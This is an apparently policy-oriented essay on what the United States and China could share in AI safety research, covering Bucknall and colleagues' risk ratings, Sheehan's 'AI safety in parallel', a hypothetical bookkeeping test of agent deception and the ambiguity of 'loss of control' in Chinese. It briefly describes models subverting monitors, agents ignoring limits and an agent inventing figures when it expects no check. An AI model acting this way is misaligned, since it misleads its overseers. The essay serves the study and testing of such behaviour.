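Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic way to assess a proposed area of cooperation. They ask whether it would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up or get ahead, expose secrets about other strategic technology (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give the rival an opening for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

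They then compare four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, including safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Opening for sabotage |
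|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals, because protocols mostly write down what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as suitable, since the parties can agree in advance on which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival might still design a checking device that secretly lets it cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people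 to find flaws. They consider the other two areas harder but don't conclude that rivals should avoid them.

The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the study deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A protocol may be safe to share partly because it has so little effect. A bigger gap for misalignment is that none of the four areas is the study of how training gives a model unintended aims. The nearest topic is testing the systems that monitor and restrain AI models, including how well they withstand models that try to subvert them. Bucknall and colleagues think testing these systems carries less risk than testing the models directly.

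Their criteria can still be used to rank misalignment research roughly by how easy it is to share. Definitions of incidents and reviews of published evidence are the easiest. Tests of a model's tendencies come next, if the tasks are harmless. Tests of monitors follow, and are riskier to share because a list of what a monitor misses also helps anyone trying to evade it. Model weights and training records are the hardest to share, since a rival could use them to copy the model or the way it was trained.

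The main dispute is over methods that make models better aligned. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not publish its own research, because Chinese developers could build the findings into open models that people everywhere use.

RAND is warier. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. The method works just as well for teaching a model Party ideology, and it makes models more useful. RAND also notes that interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which help developers who are short of advanced chips.

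RAND's concern holds for methods that change how developers build a model. It is less persuasive for findings about failure, such as evidence that rewarding agents for finishing tasks teaches them to ignore limits. However, proving such a finding requires closely guarded training records.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", which doesn't require settling these questions first. China and the United States would each make their own AI safer for their own reasons, without bargaining or waiting for each other, and would exchange information that helps both do it better. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. He thinks the most valuable information to exchange would be how to test for dangerous new abilities, including the ability to deliberately evade human control.

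He doesn't expect anyone to believe Chinese officials merely because they call a risk serious. He wants the talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. An expert can usually tell from how people talk about a problem whether they have really worked on it or are reading out a position.

He would decide what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He imagines a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and says that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If direct technical exchange seems too risky, the two sides can discuss testing in more general terms.

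The rule is sensible, but it assumes that someone can estimate both numbers before sharing the technique, and researchers have no common scale for safety. A method that stops a model from lying in tests might make it honest, or might only teach it to recognise tests. In the second case, the method would still produce the 2 percent but not the 25 percent.

The rule also assumes that people go on using the model in the same way. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that harm occurs a quarter less often per task. If the developer is reassured and gives the model a third more tasks of the same kind, the expected harm is back where it started:

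$$0.75 \times \frac{4}{3} = 1$$

RAND compares sharing safety research to sharing "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. American officials similarly feared that better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them at a higher state of readiness. For AI, the effect might be largest in the armed forces, which may hold back from using a system because it is unreliable.

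Another assumption is that both countries will act on the danger for their own sake. The evidence for this is uneven, because Chinese laboratories test much less for frontier risks than American ones do. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that they already have so many government requirements to meet that they add little voluntary testing. He sees this as a reason to help them test better, which is fair, but if Chinese testing has barely begun, the two countries are hardly acting in parallel.

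Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. It has a considerable advantage over more ambitious plans because it can begin without a treaty and does little harm if the talks collapse.

### Critics on both sides

Some people think even this goes too far. Semafor found sceptics in the United States who believed that dialogue could backfire, and the debate did not divide neatly by party. R Street supports continued talks but insists that negotiators avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics. It fears that finance ministries would agree to them because they look good at a summit. Bucknall and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, rating verification as one of the two most suitable areas for cooperation. The two differ mainly over who should do the work, as R Street objects to officials setting the measures before engineers have found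 out what can be measured.

Supporters of dialogue also set limits on it. Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer of safety measures in return for advanced chips, arguing that a half-hearted concession would not solve such a complicated problem. A May 2026 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment also rejects any such "chips for safety" deal. Brookings would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda.

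Others think the talks are much too modest. Before the September 2026 meetings, the Center for American Progress asked for five results:

- an emergency channel
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI
- a regular working group
- a joint declaration that alignment and control research should be public
- a presidential statement on misalignment and loss of control

It wanted the working group to discuss "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of the most advanced models. The governments agreed only to the channel and to further talks.

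The think tank also suggested that American officials brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. That would have been a good way to start discussing misalignment, and it would have required little new disclosure because much of the story was already public.

MIRI also thinks China is open to more, and sees signs of this from at least 2017 onward. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* takes a middle position. It expected little from the September summit after years of frustrating talks, but argued that the two governments should build channels before they needed them. However, a channel built for emergencies would not help joint research unless researchers were also given access to it.

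### Sharing one test in three ways

In a hypothetical test for deception, an American laboratory gives an AI agent a company's accounts to reconcile. One file is missing, so the agent can't finish honestly. It also learns that its supervisor will read only a short summary. The testers record whether the agent reports the missing file or makes up the figures, and whether it admits the truth when they ask. In a second version, the supervisor will check every figure. If the agent invents figures only when it expects nobody to check, incompetence is a less likely explanation.

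The laboratory chose bookkeeping because it reveals nothing about hacking or pathogens. Now it wants to share the test with a laboratory in Shanghai.

The American side could share the method: a description of the set-up, the comparison between the two versions and the rules for scoring. Shanghai could then write its own scenarios in Chinese and test its own models, and the Americans might get back an improved design. They would reveal what they count as deception and perhaps some tricks for getting a model to behave naturally in a test. But the two laboratories might build different tests and believe they had measured the same thing.

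Sharing data would solve that. If Shanghai received the accounts, instructions and transcripts, the laboratories could compare models on identical tasks and argue about particular cases. But a scenario that gets into a model's training data stops being a fair test, because the model may learn the expected answer. Bucknall and colleagues mention this problem for benchmarks in general. Transcripts would also contain samples of an advanced model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own models. The Americans could share half the scenarios, keep the rest secret and check whether Shanghai's models do much better on the half they might have seen.

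The last option is to share only results, for example that a model invented figures in 12 of 200 runs. This warns researchers in Shanghai of the problem, but without the method they can't tell whether 6 percent is alarming, and without the runs they can't check the number. The American company would also have told a rival about a weakness in its product. According to the University of Technology Sydney article, disclosing a failure may make everyone safer, but the harm falls on whoever discloses it. A company in that position will be tempted to report its best run.

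| What the laboratory shares | What each side gains | What the sharer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Both can test their own models and improve the design | Its idea of deception and some testing tricks |
| Data | Both can compare models on identical tasks | Fresh scenarios, and samples of its model's reasoning |
| Results | The recipient gets a warning; the sharer gains only if it gets results back | A weakness in its own model |

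Rivals would do best to share the test method first, then a small set of scenarios that neither needs to keep secret. Results become useful after that, because each side then knows how the other got them. The exchange would be unequal at the start. Western testers can download Chinese open models and run the test without asking anyone, but testers in Shanghai can't do that with an unreleased American model. China would therefore gain more from shared results, and the United States more from Chinese ideas about testing.

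Secure computing environments may eventually offer a way round some of these obstacles. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations in which an evaluator can test a model while the test data stay private. If the environment also protected the model, the two laboratories would need to share only the score. Both would have to trust the environment, so building it would itself be a verification project.

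### One sentence, two research programmes

Suppose the two governments sign this sentence: "The two sides will conduct joint research on AI safety to prevent loss of control." The Chinese text uses *anquan* for "safety" and *shikong* (失控) for "loss of control". Both sides are satisfied with the wording, and the American delegation goes home to study models that deceive their operators.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control in AI, and proposes one. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. This is close to what Western researchers mean by the term, and the first condition is practically a definition of misalignment.

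But the glossary gives two kinds of loss of control (*shikong*). In one, an agent departs from its set course, for instance because its objective was badly specified. The other is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists might get that knowledge from a model. In that case the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. The glossary's remedies include filters that block undesired outputs and keep generated content compliant. A Chinese team that built better filters would be preventing *shikong* and improving *anquan*, so it would have kept its promise without working on misalignment.

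The Americans could also interpret the sentence broadly. They might spend the whole project on the theft of model weights and call that "safety", since a stolen model is out of its owner's control. Each side would then have grounds to complain about the other, though neither would have lied.

The governments could avoid most of this by naming the failure itself: "Each side will test whether AI agents take actions that nobody instructed and hide them from their operators, and will give the other a description of its test methods." This sentence doesn't need *anquan*, "safety", "security" or "loss of control". Neither a filter against weapons questions nor research on theft would satisfy it. It also states what the parties must exchange, so each can tell whether the other has complied. The wording wouldn't be strange to either side, because American agencies already use "uninstructed" in their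 definition of a control incident, and the glossary describes a similar idea, an agent that leaves its set course.

Precise wording is harder to negotiate. The 2024 American-Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear weapons covers a single decision and specifies who must make it, yet it took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Vague words often make agreement possible, and a government that isn't ready to study deception will prefer the term "AI safety". If that is the reason for its preference, the other side is better off finding out before it pays for the research.

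When officials can't avoid a broad term, they can define it. Experts from Tsinghua and Brookings have done this for years. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each could see what the other meant, without forcing a common definition. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a session at which the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them. The two sides met in Munich in February 2025, in the same week and city as the British renaming.
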